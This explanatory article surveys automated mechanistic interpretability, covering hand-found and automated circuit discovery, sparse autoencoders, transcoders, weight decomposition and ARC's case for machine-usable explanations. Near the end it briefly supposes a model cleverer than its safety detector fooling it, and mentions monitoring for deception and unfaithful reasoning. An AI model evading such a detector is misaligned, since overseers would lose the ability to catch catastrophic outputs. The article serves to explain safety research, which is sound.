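# Automated mechanistic interpretability: searching neural networks for mechanisms that people may not be able to understand

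## What mechanistic interpretability looks for, and what can be automated

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Developers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of numbers. The network may therefore work very well even though its developers have no description of how it works. Researchers try to work out that description after training, much as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar machine.

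At first, people looked for mechanisms by hand, mostly in small networks. Search algorithms and AI systems now do part of the work, which raises the question of whether a person must be able to read an explanation if one program finds the mechanism and another uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Taken literally, this definition doesn't require a person to have that knowledge.

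### The parts of a transformer

Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that might come next.

Each token starts out as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it in roughly this form, leaving out some rescaling:

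$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting list, $h_L$ is the list after layer $L$, $a_k$ is what the attention heads in layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can separate what each part contributed. The parts still interact, since each computes its contribution from everything earlier layers have added.

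Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every position up to that point. The better the match, the more information the head copies across. An MLP works on one position at a time. It contains neurons, units that each output a single number, and that number is the neuron's *activation* on the given input. (The word also covers the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs.)

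Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input, or of the network's own internal state, that the network represents. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that people use the word "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters because a researcher can locate a pattern and measure its effects without knowing what it stands for.

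The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could represent each feature as one of these directions, with a little interference between features. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

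Researchers can represent a network's computation as a graph, with parts of the network as nodes and flows of information as edges. A *circuit* is the portion of that graph they consider responsible for one behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, whole MLPs or features, depending on how finely they divide the network.

### A circuit found by hand

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes one kind of sentence. For example, the right way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

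To find the heads behind this, Wang and colleagues used *ablation*, which removes a part's contribution to the network to see what changes. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the output staying near its usual value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, so that no name occurred twice. This preserved the information about grammar but removed the information about which name filled which role.

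*Patching* replaces a part's output with its value on another input. For example, a researcher can run the network on the Mary and John sentence, swap in one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measure how much the gap between the two logits shrinks. Wang and colleagues used a version that swaps the output only along chosen paths through the network, which separates a head's direct influence on its target from its influence through other heads.

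They worked backwards from the output. Using patching, they found three heads in the late layers that raised the correct name's score. These heads put most of their attention on that name, and in a separate test they copied whatever name they attended to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called them name movers. They then found four heads that steered the name movers towards Mary by turning their attention away from the repeated name. When they patched those four, the name movers attended more to John. Working back another step, they found heads that detect that a name has occurred before. Together, these heads find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

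The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some of them do not fit the recipe neatly. Two heads lower the logit of the right name. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the logits fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over their function. So removing a part can have little effect even when that part matters a great deal in the intact network.

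*Faithfulness* measures how closely a proposed circuit or explanation matches what the network does. When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the remainder kept 87% of the original gap. That figure is an average over one family of sentences. They also left all the MLPs running, so the figure depends partly on computation that nobody had explained.

A harder test is whether the account predicts anything new. If the network picks the name that appears only once, then repeating the right name should make it choose wrongly more often. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the network rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone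 could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the circuit described in that paper "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Examples are few in large part because the work takes so much labour. Five researchers wrote the paper, which covers one behaviour in one small model. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, say that circuit analyses have typically needed substantial time and several people. Better tools had not removed the problem by March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method extracted, even for prompts of only tens of words.

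### Which steps a machine can do

The work on the name circuit falls into four steps:

1. Choose the units. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads at particular positions in the sentence.
2. Find which units matter for the behaviour, by ablation and patching.
3. Describe what those units do, as with "name mover".
4. Use the description, for instance to predict which sentences will fool the network.

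Researchers can partly automate the choice of units. Instead of using the heads and neurons that the architecture supplies, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list, and use those items as the units. They still have to choose how long the list should be, and different choices yield coarser or finer features from the same network. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one choice is uniquely correct. In their view, a decomposition is good relative to a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, just as a biologist may study cells for one question and organs for another. Researchers also normally pick the behaviour, and the sentences that bring it out, by hand.

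Finding the units that matter is the step best suited to automation, because it involves repeating the same operation on tens of thousands of connections and recording the results. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the procedure that earlier researchers had followed by hand and wrote a program to run the patching. *MechRL* (2026) uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning to do the same search. Both programs return a circuit without labels, and interpreting it is a separate step.

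AI systems can now attempt that job too. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already analysed, including the GPT-2 name circuit. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments such as patching, read the results and tried again, making about 14 tool calls. Its descriptions were competitive with the published ones but did not consistently match them. The same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, so the freedom to design experiments did not help much. The human analyses were public, and the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of them, so some of the agreement may reflect recall.

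For the last step, Barez and colleagues outline a division of labour in which programs extract circuits, draft explanations and run checks, while people set the scope, audit samples and decide what follows. But prediction itself does not require a human reader. A program could compute a forecast from a description of a mechanism if the description is in a form the program can use.

### Found, readable, usable

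A machine may have found an explanation, a person may be able to read it, and a machine may be able to use it to predict the network's behaviour. None of these three properties guarantees another, though they are often confused.

People found the recipe for the name circuit, which is readable and yields predictions. But a label can be readable and still predict badly. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

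Wang and colleagues found an example of the opposite kind while testing whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same group of heads from the circuit and from the whole network, and compared the damage. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the damage should be similar in both. It was similar when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But an automatic search that built groups head by head to maximise the difference found some for which it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the 3.56 by which the intact network favours the right name. These groups mixed heads from several classes and were usually "not semantically interpretable", and nobody could explain why those heads belonged together.

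A machine found these groups, and a program given only the list of heads should be able to forecast that, on further sentences from the same templates, removing those heads will affect the circuit and the network very differently. The forecast is narrow. It covers a deliberately damaged network on one type of sentence, which is far from predicting what a large intact model will do in an unfamiliar situation. But it does show that a finding can support predictions without anyone understanding it. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility when they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and they note that most researchers have concentrated on concepts people can readily understand.

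Researchers disagree about which of these properties to insist on. Some think an explanation can be a formal object written for other programs, and that it succeeds if it yields accurate estimates of the network's behaviour, even if nobody can read it. Others want to turn mechanisms into ordinary programs and prove things about them, so that people can rely on proofs that software can check. A third group disagrees with both and thinks explanations must stay readable, because people have to judge them and act on them. Researchers whom Barez and colleagues call pragmatic think a full account of the mechanism is the wrong aim. They prefer to pick problems that matter for safety and use whatever method helps, even one that ignores the inside of the network.

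## How programs search for circuits and features

Most automated searches use the architecture's own parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, and look for the connections between them that matter for one behaviour. Others first learn new units and then search among those. Researchers usually built each method to fix a specific problem with an older one, most often that it took too much computation.

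### Cutting one connection at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a 2023 program by Conmy and colleagues, works on the connections between a model's parts, called *edges*. A program can change one term of the sum in the residual stream for one receiving head and leave it unchanged for all the others. GPT-2 small, divided into heads and MLPs, has about 32,000 edges.

The user supplies prompts that bring out a behaviour and a matching set of "corrupted" prompts that do not. One of the test behaviours was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The corrupted prompts gave a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no ending. The user also picks a threshold, $\tau$. The program then does the following:

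1. It starts with the complete graph, at the output.
2. It takes an edge leading into the current node, patches in its value from the corrupted prompt, and runs the network.
3. It measures how far the resulting probabilities have moved from those of the full network. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, the program leaves the edge out for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.
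5. It repeats this for every edge into the node, then moves to nodes further back, until it reaches the input.

If $G$ is the full network, $H$ the graph that remains and $e$ the edge on trial, the program drops $e$ when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

On the later-year task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the hand-made account. ACDC can draw its result as a diagram that is small enough for a specialist to take in, but the diagram doesn't explain what any head does.

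Besides requiring a lot of computation, the method tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour, such as the heads in the name circuit that lower the right name's logit. The program recovered those heads only when the threshold was very small. In one task, the result also depended on the order in which the program went through the edges.

A toy network shows how order can matter. Suppose it has four inputs and computes the score

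$$\min(1,\, a+b) + 0.3c + 0.01d$$

All four inputs are 1, so the score is 1.31. Ablating an input sets it to 0, and the threshold for keeping an input is a drop of 0.1 in the score. Suppose the program tries $a$ first. The first term stays at 1 because $b$ is still 1, so the score doesn't change and the program cuts $a$. With $a$ gone, removing $b$ lowers the score by 1, so the program keeps $b$. It also keeps $c$, because removing $c$ lowers the score by 0.3. Removing $d$ lowers it by only 0.01, so the program cuts $d$ and returns $b$ and $c$. If it had tried $b$ first, it would have returned $a$ and $c$.

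Both results correctly identify a small set of inputs that preserves the score, but someone who wants to know what the network uses would wrongly conclude that one of two equal inputs plays no part. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC kept only one of the heads. Real networks contain similar arrangements, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2.

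### Estimating thousands of cuts at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge it tests. On one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, it took over five hours to find the circuit for the name behaviour in GPT-2 small, using 200 example sentences. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called *attribution patching*, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used it to score every edge in the graph.

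The shortcut relies on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if an activation moved by a tiny amount, and software can compute the gradients for all activations in one backward pass through the network. To estimate what a full swap would do, the program multiplies that rate by the size of the swap:

$$\Delta L_e \approx (e_{\text{corrupt}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

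Here $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the gap between two logits, and the program takes its derivative on the clean prompt. The program runs one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get both values of every edge, and one backward pass to get the derivatives. These three passes replace thousands of runs. The program then ranks the edges by the size of the estimate and keeps the top ones.

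The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly, which it often doesn't. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, the resulting rankings recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful despite large errors in individual scores, as long as the edges that matter rank near the top. Syed and colleagues suggested using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

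Some errors are larger than a factor of two. In the toy network, $a+b$ is 2, well past the point where the first term stops growing, so a tiny change in $a$ or $b$ does nothing and both gradients are 0. They remain 0 when multiplied by the size of the swap, so the method scores the four inputs 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.01. With the same threshold, it keeps only $c$, and the network's score falls from 1.31 to 0.3. ACDC kept either $a$ or $b$. A gradient-based method also recovered neither head in the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built.

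The problem also prevents users of plain attribution patching from using KL divergence as their measure. The KL divergence between the network and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient on the clean prompt is also zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat spots by taking the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, then averaging. The technique, *integrated gradients*, comes from earlier work on which words in an input matter. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$ the score is

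$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the numbers that represent the clean and corrupted prompts at the network's input, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. With $m$ steps the method costs about $m$ times as much as the plain version. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

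In the toy network, let all four inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Until they reach one half, $a+b$ is below 1 and each of the two has a gradient of 1. After that the gradient is 0. The average is 0.5 for both, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. They add up to 1.31, the whole score. It is important that $a$ and $b$ rise together: if $b$ stayed at 1 while $a$ rose alone, $a$ would still get 0. (With only five steps, $a$ and $b$ would get 0.4 each, which is less exact but leads to the same choice.)

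| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Inputs kept | Score they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal, $a$ first | cut | kept | kept | cut | $b$, $c$ | 1.30 |
| Greedy removal, $b$ first | kept | cut | kept | cut | $a$, $c$ | 1.30 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.01 | $c$ | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | 1.30 |

The difference also appears in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. When Hanna and colleagues used the plain gradient to choose circuits of 100 or 200 edges, the edges didn't form any path through the network, so nothing was left after they removed the dead ends. The plain gradient gave a low score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which the task depends on, while integrated gradients gave it a high score. But integrated gradients did not help on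 the name task when the researchers scored edges by the logit gap. Circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the network's performance, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 80%.

### Learning which edges to keep

Scoring edges separately ignores what else is in the circuit. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjusted all the edges at the same time, in the way that one trains a network. Each edge from part $j$ to part $i$ gets a dial $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal value $y_j$, at 0 it carries the corrupted value $\tilde{y}_j$, and in between it carries a blend:

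$$\text{input to } i = \sum_{j} \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

Training adjusts the dials but leaves the network's own weights fixed. It tries to keep the output close to the full network's, while a penalty pushes as many dials as possible to 0. At the end, the program rounds each dial to 0 or 1. The method needs extra memory because the program must store every earlier part's output separately instead of adding them into one running sum.

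Bhaskar and colleagues ran the three approaches on the name task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 and removing 96.6% of the edges each time. In the table, lower divergence means a closer match to the full network.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching (plain gradient) | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
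| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

They then applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming with 13 billion parameters and 3.88 million edges, over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched once with an instruction in the prompt and once with three solved examples, using 32 H100s. The circuit for instructions had 1,041 edges and got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for solved examples had 1,464 edges and got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25%. Each contained under 0.04% of the model's edges. The two circuits shared 653 edges, far more than chance would produce, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both prompts.

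Nobody knew what the 653 edges do, and that conclusion didn't require it. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region by hand and formed a conjecture about it. They wrote that interpreting a circuit of hundreds of edges in full "remains challenging". By 2024 a program could reduce 3.88 million edges to about a thousand, but that was still too many for its developers to explain.

Learned dials can also miss interchangeable parts. In the toy network, turning off either $a$ or $b$ reduces the size penalty, while the other keeps the score up. An older dial-learning method found only one of the two heads in the OR gate.

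Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, addressed this by measuring the effect of removing whole sets of attention heads. Their program gives each head a number that sets its chance of being drawn, draws many sets, and patches the heads in each set together. It then raises the numbers for heads in the sets whose patching does the most damage. It begins with large sets and moves to smaller ones. With pairs of inputs in the toy network, removing $a$ and $b$ does damage of 1, while removing $a$ and $c$ does damage of 0.3, so the search would favour the right pair. A search over single inputs would have ranked $c$ highest.

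The program also holds some later heads at their normal values during each test, so that they can't compensate for the heads it has removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group in the name circuit in the ordinary way, the backup name movers seemed far more important than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). With later heads held at their normal values, the name movers scored higher (1.16 against 0.60). The researchers ran the method on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. It returns a ranked list of heads, which is shorter than a list of edges but omits how the heads connect.

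### Learning the units

All of these searches use components of the architecture as their units, and a single head or MLP may have many unrelated functions. Even a perfect list of the relevant MLPs would explain little if each contains thousands of polysemantic neurons. Some researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to find better units before they search for circuits.

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations $h$ and computes a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild $h$ by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry:

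$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D f$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of $D$ is one direction, which researchers treat as a candidate feature. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| h - D f \|^2 + \lambda \| f \|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second adds up the entries of $f$, so it penalises using many features or using them strongly. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features per input and a worse copy. Another version enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each overlapping feature gets its own entry in the long list.

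Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, used lists of features eight times as long as the activations, with 6,144 features per layer for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. They got the best results with 32 to 128 features active at a time. The features left 15–20% of the variation in the activations unexplained, which could be noise or part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues list other known faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that differ between training runs with different random starts.

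The output is a dictionary in which each entry pairs a direction with the passages of text that activate it most. A person or a language model can often guess a label from these passages. Single entries are therefore among the more readable things these programs produce, but reading all 65,536 entries for one layer is much harder.

Once researchers have a dictionary of features, they can run gradient searches over those features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this for the name task. Its search cut off each unimportant feature as soon as the backward pass reached it, so that the feature couldn't pass credit further back towards the input. This gave better results than scoring everything first and pruning afterwards.

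But a sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point. It gives no account of how an MLP turned one set of features into the next. A *transcoder* is a similar network with a different target: it reads what goes into an MLP and tries to produce what comes out. If $x$ is the input to the MLP, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \| \mathrm{MLP}(x) - D f(x) \|^2 + \lambda \| f(x) \|_1$$

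A researcher can then replace the MLPs with the transcoders and study this *replacement model* instead of the original. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method uses such a model, with transcoders whose features can each write to several later layers.

The method produces an *attribution graph* for one prompt. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each layer and position, and the candidate next tokens. Each edge has a weight for how much one node contributed to another. For features $s$ and $t$ that weight is roughly

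$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial f_s}$$

that is, how active $s$ was, multiplied by how strongly $t$ responds to it. To make these contributions add up neatly, the replacement model also freezes attention: each head looks wherever it looked in the original run, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved but not why it looked there, and for the name circuit the second question was most of the story.

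Pruned graphs are still large. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text, and built 86 graphs, each tracing the causes of one feature. After pruning, the median graph had 310 nodes for features in the part of the model that handles the image, and 493 for features in the part that handles the text. Even the smaller figure is more than ten times the number of heads in the name circuit, though the paper calls this "a small interpretable size". Anthropic's estimate of a few hours per graph suggests that a person can read only a small number of them.

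Later programs try to make the graphs smaller by merging nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process: it traces a graph, records what affects each node and what the node affects, groups similar nodes, and has a language model describe each group. It uses the network's own neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. This avoids the errors a replacement model makes when copying the network, but the neurons may be polysemantic.

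### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn from activations, which depend on the inputs a researcher feeds in, but the mechanism itself is in the weights. Since 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and then at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have tried to split the weights directly.

The idea is to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

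$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input ($v_c$) and writes to one direction in its output ($u_c$). There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into such pieces, so the method also requires that, on any given input, the network behave the same when all but a few pieces are removed.

According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), the Apollo version needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use. The paper's replacement trains a small helper network to estimate how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. Pieces with importance 1 therefore keep their full strength, while those with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or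 vanish. The new method found the known mechanisms in toy models better than the Apollo version did, and it could handle slightly larger models.

Random shrinking can miss parts that a decomposition wrongly marks as unimportant. Suppose a decomposition of the toy network marks both $a$ and $b$ this way. Removing either one alone doesn't lower the score. Shrinking each by a random amount lowers it by only one sixth of a point on average, because the two are rarely small together. An adversary that chooses the amounts can set both $a$ and $b$ to 0, which lowers the score by a full point.

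*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses such an adversary during training. A program searches for the combination of removals that most damages the network's behaviour, and the decomposition has to withstand it. This test would rule out the claim that neither $a$ nor $b$ matters, but not the claim that $b$ matters and $a$ doesn't, since no change to $a$ alone can lower the score. This method too can therefore settle on one of two equally good accounts.

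The researchers used it to take apart a small language model, including its attention layers, which transcoders and sparse autoencoders have handled poorly. They then built attribution graphs with pieces of the weights as nodes, and interpreted parts of those graphs. In their summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say the adversary was important for identifying the nodes that actually affected the output, which makes them doubt some of the subnetworks found with less demanding tests. The model is much smaller than the 13-billion-parameter one that edge pruning was used on, but the pieces belong to the original network, so a researcher doesn't have to trust a replacement model.

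### Searches that learn, and searches in layers

Every circuit search described so far starts from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* tested whether a program could learn to search and reuse the skill. It trained one policy, a network that chooses which edges to cut, on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. The behaviours were four variants each of the name task, the later-year task and the Python documentation task.

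The policy doesn't see the whole graph. Integrated gradients first reduce the 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything leaving one component, or stop. After each cut the program runs the network once and computes the circuit's faithfulness $f$, which is 1 for a perfect match with the full network and 0 for an empty circuit. The reward is the change in

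$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\, \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is 3,000, and $\tau$ is now a target for faithfulness. The policy earns reward for every edge it cuts, until faithfulness falls below the target and the second term becomes expensive.

Without further training, the policy returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges for seven behaviours it had not been trained on. Where people had already identified a behaviour's components by hand, the circuits contained most or all of them. A policy trained from scratch on each new behaviour, for more than twice as long as the original policy needed to adapt, produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, so some general skill at pruning had evidently carried over. A simple cut-off on the gradient scores would have discarded 30% to 50% of the edges the original policy kept, and deleting those edges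 lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

It is still worse than the older methods at finding circuits. This table gives four of the ten comparisons, with compute measured in network runs and a target faithfulness of 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (runs) | Integrated gradients: edges | Learned policy: edges (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Later years | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
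| Gendered pronouns (new to the policy) | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogisms (new to the policy) | 108 (7,682) | 3,000, target missed | 290 (2,446) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours but never reached the target on the tenth, naming a country's capital. The policy's run counts in the table leave out its training, about 600,000 runs, and the extra practice that produced the circuits shown, about 40,000 runs for each new behaviour. Without that practice, the policy uses about 5,800 fewer runs per behaviour than ACDC, so it would need around a hundred behaviours to make up for its training, and its circuits would be even larger. With the practice, it uses more runs per behaviour than ACDC, so it would never make up for its training. The result matters more as a demonstration that a program can learn to search than as a way to save runs, and so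 far it has been shown only in GPT-2 small. The author excluded one well-studied behaviour, repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text, because its circuit is so spread out that the policy would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

Hierarchical search is meant to work on much larger models. Uddin and colleagues' program builds an attribution graph, merges tightly connected features into clusters, and merges those into larger clusters. A second network then predicts which of the large clusters belong to the circuit, and the program searches only within those, down to individual features. Finally, it ablates the chosen features and drops any that make no difference. On addition with remainders, the paper reports a circuit of 49 features and 341 edges in GPT-2 small that keeps 97% of the model's accuracy, and one of 347 features and 8,923 edges in the 70-billion-parameter Llama that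 keeps 82%. On a test of everyday common sense, it also reports a circuit of 734 features and 18,456 edges in the 7-billion-parameter Llama that keeps 74%.

If the results hold, these are the largest models in which any method described here has found a circuit, but the paper contains enough errors and inconsistencies that its numbers need independent confirmation. One table gives the time for the largest model as 28,400 seconds, just under eight hours, and another gives it as 28.4 hours. The paper reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small finished in four hours, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that each added node doubles the computation such a search requires. The reference list misattributes edge pruning. The method leaves out attention heads, so it would miss most of what Wang and colleagues found in the name circuit.

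Uddin and colleagues doubt that the result is an explanation in the usual sense, even if the figures hold up. They write that a circuit of 347 features and 8,923 edges "may exceed human interpretability limits", which could defeat the purpose of looking for it.

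## The view that explanations can be written for machines

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, think an explanation could be useful even if it is too large for a person to follow. They want to write explanations in a formal language and give them to an algorithm that estimates how often a network will do something dangerous.

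### How ARC arrived at this view

Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, described the original problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. A model predicts that the cameras in a vault will show a diamond over the next hour. The prediction may be based on the diamond staying where it is or on a thief tampering with the cameras. Christiano wanted a program to tell these cases apart, and the program would need an explanation of how the model's weights normally lead it to predict a diamond. He didn't expect anyone to prove such things about a complex model, so he looked for a formal kind of explanation that demands less than proof.

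ARC first tried to define one in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper on *heuristic arguments*, the kind of reasoning that gives mathematicians a good guess at an answer they can't yet prove. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the paper, described these arguments as "a way of formalizing, essentially, what a mechanism is".

Another 2022 post from ARC, Christiano's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, separates finding an explanation from making it readable. Christiano thought finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any at all. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If explaining one of its behaviors, such as using "happy" and "smile" together, took that many numbers, nobody could understand the explanation. But training had already found 175 billion numbers that make the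 model work, so a similar search might find the numbers that explain it. The search would need a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check candidates.

Christiano also gave a counterexample to the simplest version of this hope, that an explanation never has to be larger than the system it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off under rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining why two parts of the grid tend to switch on in sequence might require describing a travelling pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rules. He answered his own counterexample by arguing that such a pattern only matters if it often arises by chance, in which case a program that searches random grids should find it about as quickly as the simulation does. He called the general claim plausible but said he had no strong argument for it.

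In 2022 Christiano treated readability as an extra requirement that ARC could do without. By 2025, when it published *Competing with sampling*, ARC expected most networks to be too complex for people to understand in full. The paper says that an explanation could be as large as the network and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC wants a full understanding that an algorithm can use, and it describes almost all other interpretability research as aiming for a partial understanding that people can have.

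### The argument

ARC's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A powerful model could do great harm through outputs it produces very rarely.
2. Running the model on random inputs can't measure how often it produces them.
3. Knowledge of the model's structure can.
4. The structure is too complex for people to understand in full.
5. So a program has to find the structure, and a program has to use it.

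Rare outputs matter because people run a popular model so many times. If it answers a billion requests a day, it will do a one-in-a-billion thing about once a day. ARC imagines training such behaviour away with the help of a detector, a second AI system that labels each output as catastrophic or not. One process would search for the kinds of input that lead to catastrophic outputs, while another adjusted the model to produce fewer of them. Both processes need to know how likely a catastrophic output is. (A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem.)

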